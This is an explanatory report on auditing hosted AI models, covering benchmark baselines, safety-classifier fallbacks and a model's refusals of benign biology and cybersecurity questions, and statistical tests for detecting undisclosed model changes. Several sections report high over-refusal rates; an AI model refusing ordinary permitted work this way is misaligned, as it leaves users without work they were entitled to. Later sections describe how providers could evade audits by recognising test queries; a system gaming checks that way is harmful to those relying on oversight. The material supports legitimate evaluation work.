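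The flaw in the APEX-Agents comparison is its inconsistent baseline. In June, Mercor reported that the original model scored 45.0% and used an average of 924,000 tokens per run. In July, it reported 43.6% and 1.37 million tokens for the same model. The 1.4-point difference in score is within the 4.1-point margin of error, but it is unexplained and more than four times the change that the comparison is supposed to measure.

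### Two scores from one set of answers

Testers had already run into this problem in June, before the stricter classifier arrived. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), by Vals AI, which runs public and private benchmarks, describes a high rate of refusals, especially on questions about biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI therefore had Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, the two models together scored 93.18% and ranked second. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th.

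Those two scores let us estimate *f*, the share of questions that Fable 5 refused. The 37.6-point gap between them is *f* × *B*, the part of the score that came from Opus 4.8's answers. Opus 4.8 can't have been right more than 100% of the time, so *f* is at least 37.6%. Fable 5 got 55.56% of all the questions right by itself, so it answered at least that many, and *f* is at most 44.4%. If the two models were equally accurate on the questions they answered, *f* was about 40% and both were right about 93% of the time. The lower score is not evidence that Fable 5 knew less science.

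The same change to the scoring rule lowered Fable 5's overall Vals Index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few tasks in the index triggered a refusal. A composite score can stay almost the same while the model becomes nearly unusable in one subject for customers without the fallback.

For Fable 5.1, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the number of diverted tasks as well as both scores, which is enough to solve the formula exactly. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 served as fallbacks. The "SRE" in SRE Bench stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The last two columns are calculated from the others, and all scores are percentages.

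| Test | Diverted tasks | Score with fallback | Score with diversions failed | Fable 5.1 on its own tasks (*A*) | Fallback on diverted tasks (*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02 | 79.03 | 86.5 | 69.6 |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90 | 10.69 | 41.8 | 16.4 |

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it finished alone (42%), while the older models used as fallbacks solved 32 of the 195 they took over (16%). Either the older models are much weaker at this work or the diverted tasks were harder. A tester could find out by giving the older models the other 67 tasks. If they solved about 16% of those, their weakness would explain the gap, but a score of about 42% would mean that the diverted tasks were harder.

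Fable 5.1 scores 41.8% on SRE Bench when the blocked tasks are left out. This equals its score with the classifiers off only if the blocked tasks were of average difficulty, which outsiders can't check unless they can switch off the classifiers.

Artificial Analysis (2026) published one blended score, 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, with fallbacks on about 8% of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, with 9% of questions diverted to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 alone scored about 46% on the exam, so if it did as well on the diverted questions, it contributed about 4 points. Counting those questions as failures would leave roughly 49%, still the best result at the time. The choice of how to score fallbacks matters much less here than on GPQA Diamond.

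The share of diverted tasks depends heavily on the test. On GDPval-AA, its benchmark of everyday professional work, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on only 2% of tasks. Reports also use different units. Anthropic expected fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that fallbacks had supplied about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens. A blocked task may produce very few tokens or very many, so the figures of 8% in June and 4% in September don't prove that the safeguards had become half as intrusive.

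By September, Artificial Analysis also listed the original Fable 5 at 62 instead of 64.9. The two figures are comparable only if the tests and the scoring stayed the same. Testing firms revise their indexes, so the drop may not be an effect of July's classifier.

The published share of refused tasks doesn't always match the published scores. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 finished alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in, and 22.0% overall. If Opus 4.8 had stepped in on 35% of the tasks, the overall rate should be about 21.0%. A rate of 22.0% implies that it stepped in on only about 15%, and rounding can't explain the difference. The evaluators may have counted a task as refused if the classifier blocked any single step, but used a narrower rule when they divided up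 the scores.

The exam results show no sign that the diverted tasks were harder, though the evidence is thin. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Opus 4.8 working alone passed 15.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 had finished by itself, slightly less than the 17.6% it passed when it stepped in for Fable 5. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports 122 tasks in version 1.1 of the test. If June's run was about that size, Fable 5 refused about 43 tasks. Even the 5.2-point gap between the tasks Fable 5 finished alone and the diverted ones would then have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a difference of two points could easily be chance.

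Some testers don't notice refusals. Caura.ai, which has a commercial interest in AI governance, runs a benchmark in which ten models grade one another's answers to 200 questions. In its July 2 results, described in *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026), Fable 5 had the best win rate in head-to-head comparisons but came third on average score, with 8.35 out of 10 against 8.48 for Opus 4.8. Six of its answers were refusals, which the API returns as successful calls with no text. The software logged them as successes, and the other models gave the blank answers about 1 out of 10. Without those six, Fable 5 would average about 8.58 and rank first.

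Caura.ai had left the fallback off. When it replayed four basic biology questions that Fable 5 had refused in an earlier run, such as how a cell divides, the model refused all four again. Six blank answers in 200 can decide a comparison of average scores but hardly change a win rate, which is another reason that votes like Arena's may stay flat after a classifier change.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined in June to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5. It requires companies to retain no data when it sends them its semi-private questions, but Anthropic insisted on keeping every prompt and answer for 30 days. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Fable 5 got a score later, but a score obtained only after an update can't serve as a baseline for that update.

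### How many questions a retest needs

Almost any test can detect a 60-point fall in a model's score, but detecting a three-point fall, which is closer to what careful safety training might cause, takes far more questions than most people expect.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly before an update and 77% after. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the tester draws a new set of questions for each run, the number needed per run is about:

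*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies before and after the update. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The formula gives about 2,900 questions.

The test needs far fewer questions if the tester asks the same ones both times, because a hard question is hard in both runs and most of the variation cancels out. Only the questions whose result changes carry information about the update's effect. If the result changes on a tenth of all questions, a three-point fall means that 6.5% go from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. The expression in square brackets then becomes 0.1, and the tester needs about 870 questions.

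| Fall from 80% to | New questions each time | Same questions, a tenth of results changing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 290 | 80 |
| 75% | 1,090 | 310 |
| 77% | 2,940 | 870 |
| 79% | 25,600 | 7,850 |

Many respected benchmarks are too small to reliably detect a fall of a few points. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and two independent sets of that size would reliably reveal a fall from 93% only if it was about 9 points or more. With BridgeMind's 12 tasks and a score of 86.2, the standard error is about 10 points for one run and 14 for the difference between two. The 60-point fall is more than four times the latter, so it wasn't luck, but a real fall of 20 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

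Repeated runs help when good questions are scarce. Suppose 10% of results change, 7% through random variation and 3% because of the update. If the tester runs every question five times before and after the update and compares the averages, the random part shrinks to a fifth, and about 380 questions are enough. That takes 1,900 answers from each version instead of 870, so repetition uses more computing but requires fewer questions. Zhou's finding that extra runs help only a little came from ranking different models. This test compares a model with its earlier version on the same tasks, so the choice of tasks adds less uncertainty.

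When an update changes a classifier, counting fallbacks requires far fewer questions than comparing scores. Suppose an update raises the share of diverted tasks from 2% to 8%, and the fallback model is 10 points less accurate than the main model. The score would fall by only 0.6 points. With new questions for each run, detecting that drop would take about 70,000 questions per run, while detecting the rise in fallbacks would take about 200. Counting fallbacks works only if the company labels them honestly, and it would not have caught Fable 5's hidden limits.

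### A retest that others can repeat

An outside group could follow these steps:

1. Before any update, choose the tasks and the scoring code, and decide which comparison is the main one.
2. Record the exact model ID, effort setting, system prompt, harness version and fallback setting, and use the same ones after the update.
3. Run every task several times, spread over several days, both before and after.
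4. Run a second model that has not changed on the same days.
5. Save every answer, along with the name of the model that wrote it and the reason it stopped.
6. Publish the score with fallbacks, the score with diversions counted as failures, and the number of tasks diverted.
7. Release enough of the tasks and raw answers for others to check the scoring, and keep the rest private.

Testers have to collect a baseline early because companies often announce an update only when it takes effect, and by then it is too late. Choosing the main comparison in advance also prevents a tester from picking the worst result afterwards. With 20 unrelated benchmarks and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

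The tasks should include some in the subjects that the safeguards cover and some far from them, as Mercor's two benchmarks did. A label such as "security" does not reliably predict what a classifier will block. In June, Endor Labs, a software-security company, ran 200 security-related coding tasks on Fable 5 and saw no blocks, though Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of cybersecurity questions. Endor Labs' tasks would have made a good baseline for July, since any new blocks on them would probably have come from the new classifier.

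Settings and harnesses can change a score by more than most updates do. ARC Prize scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring and planning in unfamiliar environments, while Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. OpenAI then said Sol could beat Opus 5 with OpenAI's latest API and two additional settings. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize's François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every API customer can use, if the settings and cost are "clearly reported", but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. In a before-and-after test, keeping the settings fixed matters more than which reasonable settings the tester chooses.

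Even careful organisations get different results from what appears to be the same test. Vals AI measured Fable 5 at 80.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June, and Anthropic measured it at 84.3%, both with the fallback on. If somebody took Anthropic's figure as the baseline and retested on Vals AI's set-up, an unchanged product would seem to have lost almost four points.

Testing the unchanged second model helps catch faults in the test itself. If an updated harness or a broken scoring script lowers both models' scores by five points, the tester knows not to blame the safety update. Mercor reported the same 45.3% for Opus 4.8 on APEX-SWE in June and July, presumably from a single run. Running Opus 4.8 again in July would have made the finding about Fable 5 stronger.

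Testers need logs of every step of a task. In June, Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so a tester who saved only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. When LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis, most refusals on most of its benchmarks came after the model had started the analysis. In the median case, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. Labeling such a task simply "refused" or "answered" would be misleading, because two models may have contributed to the result.

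Private questions matter most when an update changes the weights. If only a classifier has changed, a model that memorised the answers during training has the same advantage in both runs, so the comparison is still fair. But an update that changes the weights may have trained the model on text containing the questions, and the resulting gain in score could hide a loss of ability. Endor Labs checks whether a model solved each problem or recalled a published fix, which reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.

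Keeping test questions private is difficult because the company that hosts a model receives every question the model is asked. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, a question stays private only until its first use. A tester can reuse one group of questions and add a smaller new group each time. If scores rise on the old questions but not on the new ones, leakage is a likely cause. The tester should also test the version that customers can buy, because companies have sometimes submitted variants tuned for leaderboards.

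### Daily public trackers

Some programmers test models continuously instead of waiting for announcements. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a MarginLab tracker that tests Claude Code on a fixed set of software tasks every day. Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025 prompted the project, and MarginLab has no ties to the companies that make the models.

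The tracker follows several of the steps above. It has a baseline before each update, repeats the same tasks and is run by outsiders. It always uses the newest release of Claude Code and the best current model, which suits its purpose of tracking what users receive. But when the score drops, its results can't show whether the cause was a change in the harness or in the model. A second daily run with an old version of Claude Code would help to distinguish them, as long as the old version still worked.

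The small sample is the bigger weakness. In January 2026, the tracker was following Opus 4.5 and ran 50 tasks once a day. At a pass rate near 50%, the 90% margin of error on one day's result is about 12 points either way. The tracker's operators acknowledged that the daily margins were too wide to be very useful and recommended the weekly figures. For a week of 350 attempts, the margin is between 4 and 5 points. It is somewhat smaller for detecting a change, because the tasks stay the same.

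Weekly averages can miss short faults. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar told the tracker's readers that the company had introduced a fault in the Claude Code harness on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. A two-day fault would affect only two daily runs, or 100 attempts. Even with an exactly known baseline, such a fault would have to lower the pass rate by about 14 points for the tracker to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

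A second tracker, described in Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, plotted each day's pass rate for Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools like a share price, with a 90% interval around it. Nine or ten of 95 such intervals can be expected to miss the true rate even if neither product changes, so one bad day on the chart means very little. The share-price format also draws attention to daily movements, which are mostly noise. A run of low days is more informative, especially if it starts on the date of a known update.

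A co-author of SWE-bench recommended that MarginLab use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day. MarginLab's operators estimated that 50 tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, so running 300 tasks five times would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day. A cheaper plan would be to keep the small daily run, test each new model once on the large set as a baseline, and repeat the large test when the company announces an update or the daily results stay low for a week.

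## Detecting a change from outside the company

A tracker needs thousands of answers to detect a drop in quality of a few points. Checking whether a hosted model still answers the same way as before, without judging whether the answers are good, costs much less. Retraining that leaves a benchmark score unchanged will usually still change how often the model picks one word over another, which a tester can measure.

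### Same model or changed model

The tester has to decide between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the service still draws its answers from the same probabilities as before, and the alternative is that the probabilities have changed for at least some questions. The tester can err by reporting a change that didn't happen, which is a false alarm, or by failing to report a real one, which is a miss. The power of a test is the share of real changes it catches.

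Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times to choose blue, green or red, then repeats the test after an update.

| Answer | Before | After | Expected in each column if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 60 | 42 | 51 |
| Green | 25 | 33 | 29 |
| Red | 15 | 25 | 20 |

The expected count is the average of the two columns. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps between the actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

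χ² = 2 × (9² ÷ 51 + 4² ÷ 29 + 5² ÷ 20) ≈ 6.8

With three possible answers, an unchanged model gives a value of 6.8 or more about 3.4% of the time, which is the p-value. A tester who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would report a change. With the same proportions but only 50 answers in each column, the p-value would be 18%, and the tester would not report a change. Blue is no better an answer than red, so the result doesn't show whether the model's answers got better or worse.

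Tests that run often need a lower false-alarm rate. An hourly test with a 5% rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year if the model never changed.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Before a model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the text. A probability of 50% has a log-probability of about −0.69, and a probability of 1% has one of about −4.6. A tester with these numbers can calculate a token's probability directly. A tester who saw only the text would need about 600 answers to estimate a 60% probability with a standard error of two percentage points.

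*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on these numbers, which vary even between identical requests. Over two weeks in August 2025, the team repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x", and the log-probability of each likely next token fluctuated around a steady average. The cause is again rounding, which varies with the chip and the other requests in the batch. A tester who compared single readings from different days would constantly raise false alarms.

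Averaging gets around this:

1. Send "x" ten times, ask for a single token each time, and record the log-probabilities of the top tokens.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each set of ten, and measure the distance between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle the 20 readings into two random groups of ten, many times over, and measure the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

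The distance is

*S* = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *n* is the number of different tokens observed, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later sets. The noise in an average of ten readings is about a third of the noise in one reading, while a real shift stays the same size. The shuffling reveals how large a distance noise alone would produce, so the tester doesn't need to know in advance how noisy the service is.

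To measure how small a change the test could detect, the team built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 slightly altered versions of a model. Some versions were trained for a further 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. Others had some weights removed or random noise added. The team applied TinyChange to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each test by the chance that it gives a higher distance to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so guessing would score 50%. Log-probability tracking scored 91.5%, compared with 87.8% for repeating 100 algebra questions.

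The test could reliably detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues' safety training went through 1,000 examples five times, so a commercial safety update to the main weights should be easy to detect if large models behave like these small ones. LoRA is harder to detect. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one ordinary step. LoRA is a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which Anthropic listed among the methods for Fable 5's hidden limits.

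Sending one request an hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. Collecting ten new readings would take ten hours.

The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. The team tried every endpoint (one model as served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) supplied them. A survey in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that Anthropic's API did not supply them in March 2025. Unless that has changed, nobody outside the company can use this method on Claude.

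The team also monitored 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's readings with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the distance between them was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. Because the suspected changes were not confirmed, the false-alarm rate is unknown. The strict threshold probably keeps that rate low, but it would also miss small changes, including any at OpenAI.

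### Tests that need only text

When a service returns only words, a tester can compare two collections of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, based on how often two answers have the same token in the same position. For one-word answers, this is the chance that two answers match. In the colour example, two answers from before the update match 44.5% of the time, two from after it match 34.8%, and one from each match 37.2%. The discrepancy is 44.5 + 34.8 − 2 × 37.2, or about 4.9 points. It would be zero if the answer frequencies were the same before and after the update.

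The questions don't have to be about the subject an update targets. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on programming data, the way it continued Wikipedia passages changed too. Their test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the service each question only once. The tester runs a genuine copy of the model, generates 100 answers to the same question, and scores these and the service's answer by how unlikely their words are according to that copy. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many questions. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from this. A provider would find it hard to recognise the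 test because the questions come from real conversations and none is repeated. But the tester needs a copy of the weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude.

The cheapest text test uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are practically tied, like "know" and "have" in Yuan and colleagues' example. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts "border inputs". With randomness turned off, most prompts produce the same first token every time, and a small change to the weights rarely alters it. On a border input, rounding determines which of the two tokens the model produces, so the answer varies. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model produces the same token every time. To find border inputs, the tester sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce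 different answers. The tester then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and three more answers to each at every later check.

A single border input gives weak evidence. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all agree a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³) even when the model hasn't changed. The team therefore averaged over the five prompts, and in live monitoring counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days.

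Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed their test to check resellers, which sell access to other companies' models. It asks five simple multiple-choice questions, much like the one about colours, 50 times each. It then compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from a trusted source, usually the developer's own service. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question. Because the two models may differ on only one question, the method combines the p-values so that a single very small one can decide the result. The test works on closed models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

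| Test | Requests per check | Published cost | Controlled trials | Live services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | Under $1 per audit | Median power of 77.4%, with 5% false alarms | 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed from Meta's weights |
| Rank-based test | 100, plus 10,000 answers from the tester's copy | None given | Average power of 39–64% against 4-bit versions and 5–13% against 8-bit ones, with 5% false alarms | Llama differed at both providers tried; Mistral and Gemma passed at one each |
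| Border inputs | 15 | $0.52 a year per endpoint, checked hourly | 90% chance of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one | 8 lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days |
| Multiple-choice questions | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% of decisions correct for each of four models | Not tried on live resellers |

The controlled results are not directly comparable because the trials involved different changes. The 99.5% figure is for distinguishing one model from another, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Claude Opus 5.5. Retraining one of those models for safety would probably change its answers much less than replacing it with the other. The rank-based figures average over every possible share of substituted traffic, from none to all. The rank-based test's power of 5% against some 8-bit versions is no better than its false-alarm rate, so it can't detect them.

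The live results for border inputs include one of the few confirmed changes. Together AI's public changelog records that on January 29, 2026 it redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. However, the researchers selected only cheap endpoints for their main survey and found border inputs on at most 78% of them. Two endpoints had no usable border inputs because the provider hid the model's reasoning, which included the first token. The method's success rate on the most expensive closed models is therefore uncertain.

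### What a detected change can mean

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that sends an endpoint 800 very short requests every few hours, compares the answers with a baseline, and publishes the results. In November 2025, it detected a change at nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 on the provider DeepInfra, and none on the service run by Moonshot, the model's developer. An endpoint that seems to change every few hours probably uses a mixture of hardware or settings. In December 2025, the system raised an alarm about a model served by the provider Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to a different hardware supplier.

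Harmless changes in settings can cause alarms too. When Miao and colleagues made minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt or slightly altering the randomness, their test wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. When they told DeepSeek Flash to answer in lower case or in a particular data format, the test flagged it at least 99% of the time, though the model had not changed. A revised system prompt in a consumer app could easily have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing always flagged one Mistral endpoint because the service omitted a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

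A tester can allow for such differences by requiring stronger evidence, but this makes real changes easier to miss. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, set thresholds high enough to tolerate the settings that honest providers use. With 200 requests, the rank-based test and Model Equality Testing then had no power to detect a provider that secretly sent 10% of its traffic to another model. The company's method adjusts for a general shift across all the answers and counts individual answers that remain very unlikely. It caught the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time. At each of 26 honest endpoints, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API fees, but the tester also needs a copy of the weights.

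A change that comes from new weights may still be an improvement. Gao and colleagues compared their distance with differences in accuracy on a set of programming problems. The distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation and did not show which version was better. An alarm adds little after an announced safety update, since the change is already public. It is more useful when a company says that nothing has changed. Even then, an alarm about a fixed Claude model ID would not show that Anthropic had broken its promise, because the promise doesn't cover the serving infrastructure. The sensible response to an alarm is a capability retest, which can show whether the change matters.

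### Changes that escape detection

Closed models have no public reference copy. A tester can compare a reseller's version of Claude with Anthropic's own service, but can compare Anthropic's service only with its earlier answers. Fable 5's hidden limits were present from the first day, so a before-and-after test could not have found them. A customer with access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might have been able to use Mythos 5 as a reference, if it did not have the same limits.

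General questions would also have missed those limits because the limits affected so few requests. Even if they had struck the expected 0.03% of traffic at random, a test of 250 requests would have had only a 7% chance of including an affected answer, and one altered answer among 250 would be impossible to notice. In reality, a tester would have had to ask about training infrastructure to have any chance of detecting the limits, because a question about colours would never have triggered them.

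Mixing models hides a change in a similar way. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* simulated a provider that sent 20% of requests to a compressed version of a large Llama model. Model Equality Testing detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, which is roughly its false-alarm rate. Detection also depends on how similar the two models are. In one *API-TAIL* trial, 10% of requests went to the previous release of the same Qwen model on its developer's platform, and the test never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. The versions of a model before and after a safety update are also similar, so these tests would probably miss an update that a company first released to a small share of users.

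Most of the tests are also poorly suited to finding a cut in reasoning effort. Miao and colleagues turn reasoning off where they can, and the tests based on first tokens stop before the model has reasoned. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, test effort directly with a set of similar puzzles. They send each puzzle twice, in random order, once at the effort level the customer pays for and once at a lower level. If a reseller secretly treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better. The higher-effort answer would then be better seven times in a row only 0.8% of the time, so such a run is good evidence that the reseller is treating the two levels differently.

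The method adds up this evidence in a way that keeps the chance of wrongly passing a dishonest reseller at or below 5%, no matter when the tester stops. Some models needed only 14 requests, which cost about $0.001. Six of seven commercial resellers failed on at least one model, but a failure doesn't prove cheating, because seven of the 27 models in the main trial could not pass. Passing also doesn't prove that the customer received the full amount of reasoning. If OpenAI did reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's max setting in July 2026, max would still pass as long as it gave better answers than the lower setting used for comparison.

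A provider can save the genuine model for tests it recognises, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes how this could work with known benchmark questions, and a single "x" sent every hour would be even easier to spot. Providers can also withdraw the data a test depends on, or make it more expensive to collect. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made log-probability tracking there about 12 times as expensive, though there is no sign that this was the purpose.

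A tester can make test queries harder to recognize by using ordinary questions, several accounts and irregular times. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also argue that being caught evading a test would damage a provider's reputation more than being caught making an undisclosed change. These tests are still better at finding accidents, such as Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025, than at ruling out deliberate concealment. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that no software test available to users is reliable against a determined provider, and recommends hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of the software it is running.

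## What system cards and update notices establish

Outsiders can detect that a hosted model has changed, but they usually depend on the developer to explain what changed. Developers do so in system cards published at release and in shorter notices afterwards. Claude Fable 5 has an unusually full record of both. Anthropic revised the model's system card twice in June 2026, then announced changes to the classifiers on Fable 5 or its successor on June 30, August 7 and September 1.

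### The Fable 5 system card

One system card covers both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic chose which to test "depending on context", using Mythos 5 to show what the underlying model could do and Fable 5 to show what the public would get, and promised to label each result. Testing Mythos 5 makes sense for dangerous abilities, because leaving the safeguards on would understate the risk. But many tests have a score for only one of the two, and a reader needs both to tell whether a lower score comes from a weaker model or a stricter classifier.

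The rule also depends on accurate labels. On June 11, Anthropic corrected charts in three sections, two of them on programming tests, that had been labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". For the two days before that, anyone reading those charts would have mistaken the as-served model's scores for the underlying model's.

The system card for Fable 5.1 uses the product's name in two ways. Anthropic first defines Fable 5.1 as the version with safeguards. But in the tests of harmful and harmless requests, the name refers to the model with the Claude.ai system prompt and without the extra production safeguards. In that form, the model refused 0.34% of sensitive but harmless requests. The product's false-positive rate would also have to count harmless requests that the classifiers blocked.

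The same table gives 0.59% for the original Fable 5, which had scored 0.49% in June. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its tests. Comparing the two cards directly would therefore show an improvement of 0.15 points, while the improvement within the same table is 0.25 points.

The June card describes a third way for users to tell that a classifier has intervened, besides the notices in the apps and the labels in API responses. In "some Claude interfaces", which the card does not name, fallback is automatic and the software emits a "session event". Software can count these events, but a person will see them only if the interface displays them.

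The card's changelog is useful but incomplete. The June 11 entry records that Anthropic had changed its safeguards on frontier AI development and lists the rewritten sections, but it does not include the old description or mention that the original limits were hidden from users. The chapter on model welfare keeps some background, but the original passage survives mainly because Willison and Interconnects quoted it. Without outside copies, a later reader could learn that the description had changed but not exactly what Anthropic first told its customers.

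The changelog's last entry is dated June 25, so it omits the stricter classifier introduced on July 1. The card's as-served scores describe the product as it was in June, but a customer reading the card in July would have found no warning that they were out of date.

### Three claims about false positives

A claim about false positives is hard to interpret without knowing which requests the company tested, how many it blocked before the change, and how many harmful requests now get through. The last figure matters because a company could eliminate false positives by switching the classifier off. Users also need to know how the change affects the quality of their work. The table shows how much of this information Anthropic supplied.

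| Notice | Test set | Starting rate | Harmful requests missed | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30: more false positives in coding | None given | None given | Under 1%, for one reported technique | No scores |
| August 7: about 85% fewer biology fallbacks | "Our testing", not described in the main text | None in the main text | No rate in the main text | No scores |
| September 1: 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives | Described in the system card, but not tied to the 60% | Charts of block rates for some defensive work | Near-perfect detection on Anthropic's own examples | Scores for a new model with new safeguards |

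When Anthropic apologised for the hidden limits earlier in June, it said it was tuning its biology and cybersecurity classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the statement in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Less than three weeks later, the June 30 notice announced a change in the opposite direction for coding. Anthropic was open about this but gave no figure, so a programmer couldn't tell whether to expect one extra block a month or ten a day. Only outside tests such as Mercor's showed how large the loss could be.

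After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. Anthropic lists debugging, secure coding and log analysis as benign, so blocking any of them is a false positive by the company's own standard. Outsiders can use the list to build a test. However, Anthropic warns that the classifiers may change over time, so the standard could change too.

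Anthropic also uses "false positive" in two ways. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September launch post, it means flagging benign content. In the accompanying system card, it means flagging something the classifier is "not intended to block", so benign requests that fall within the deliberate safety margin don't count. Under the second definition, a company could reduce its false positives by declaring a wider margin, without letting any more requests through.

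Anthropic's August notice, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), describes in some detail how the company rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says it then checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. "Generally" could mean a miss rate of 0.1% or 10%, an important difference for a classifier meant to stop biological weapons.

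The 85% figure has also changed meaning. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September Anthropic applied it only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If those requests made up half of all biology fallbacks, cutting their fallbacks by 85% would reduce the total by only 42.5%. The August version is a stronger claim because it requires at least 85% of the old fallbacks to have come from requests that the new classifier allows. That is possible, since Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

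Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions" but left out the qualification. A virologist who read that could reasonably have expected an improvement, although Anthropic said in its notice that virology questions would still go to an Opus model.

Blocked biology questions fell back to Opus 4.8 in June and to the newer Opus 5 by August, a separate improvement that went unmentioned. Users would probably have received better answers even if the number of fallbacks had stayed the same, so counting fallbacks would not measure this improvement.

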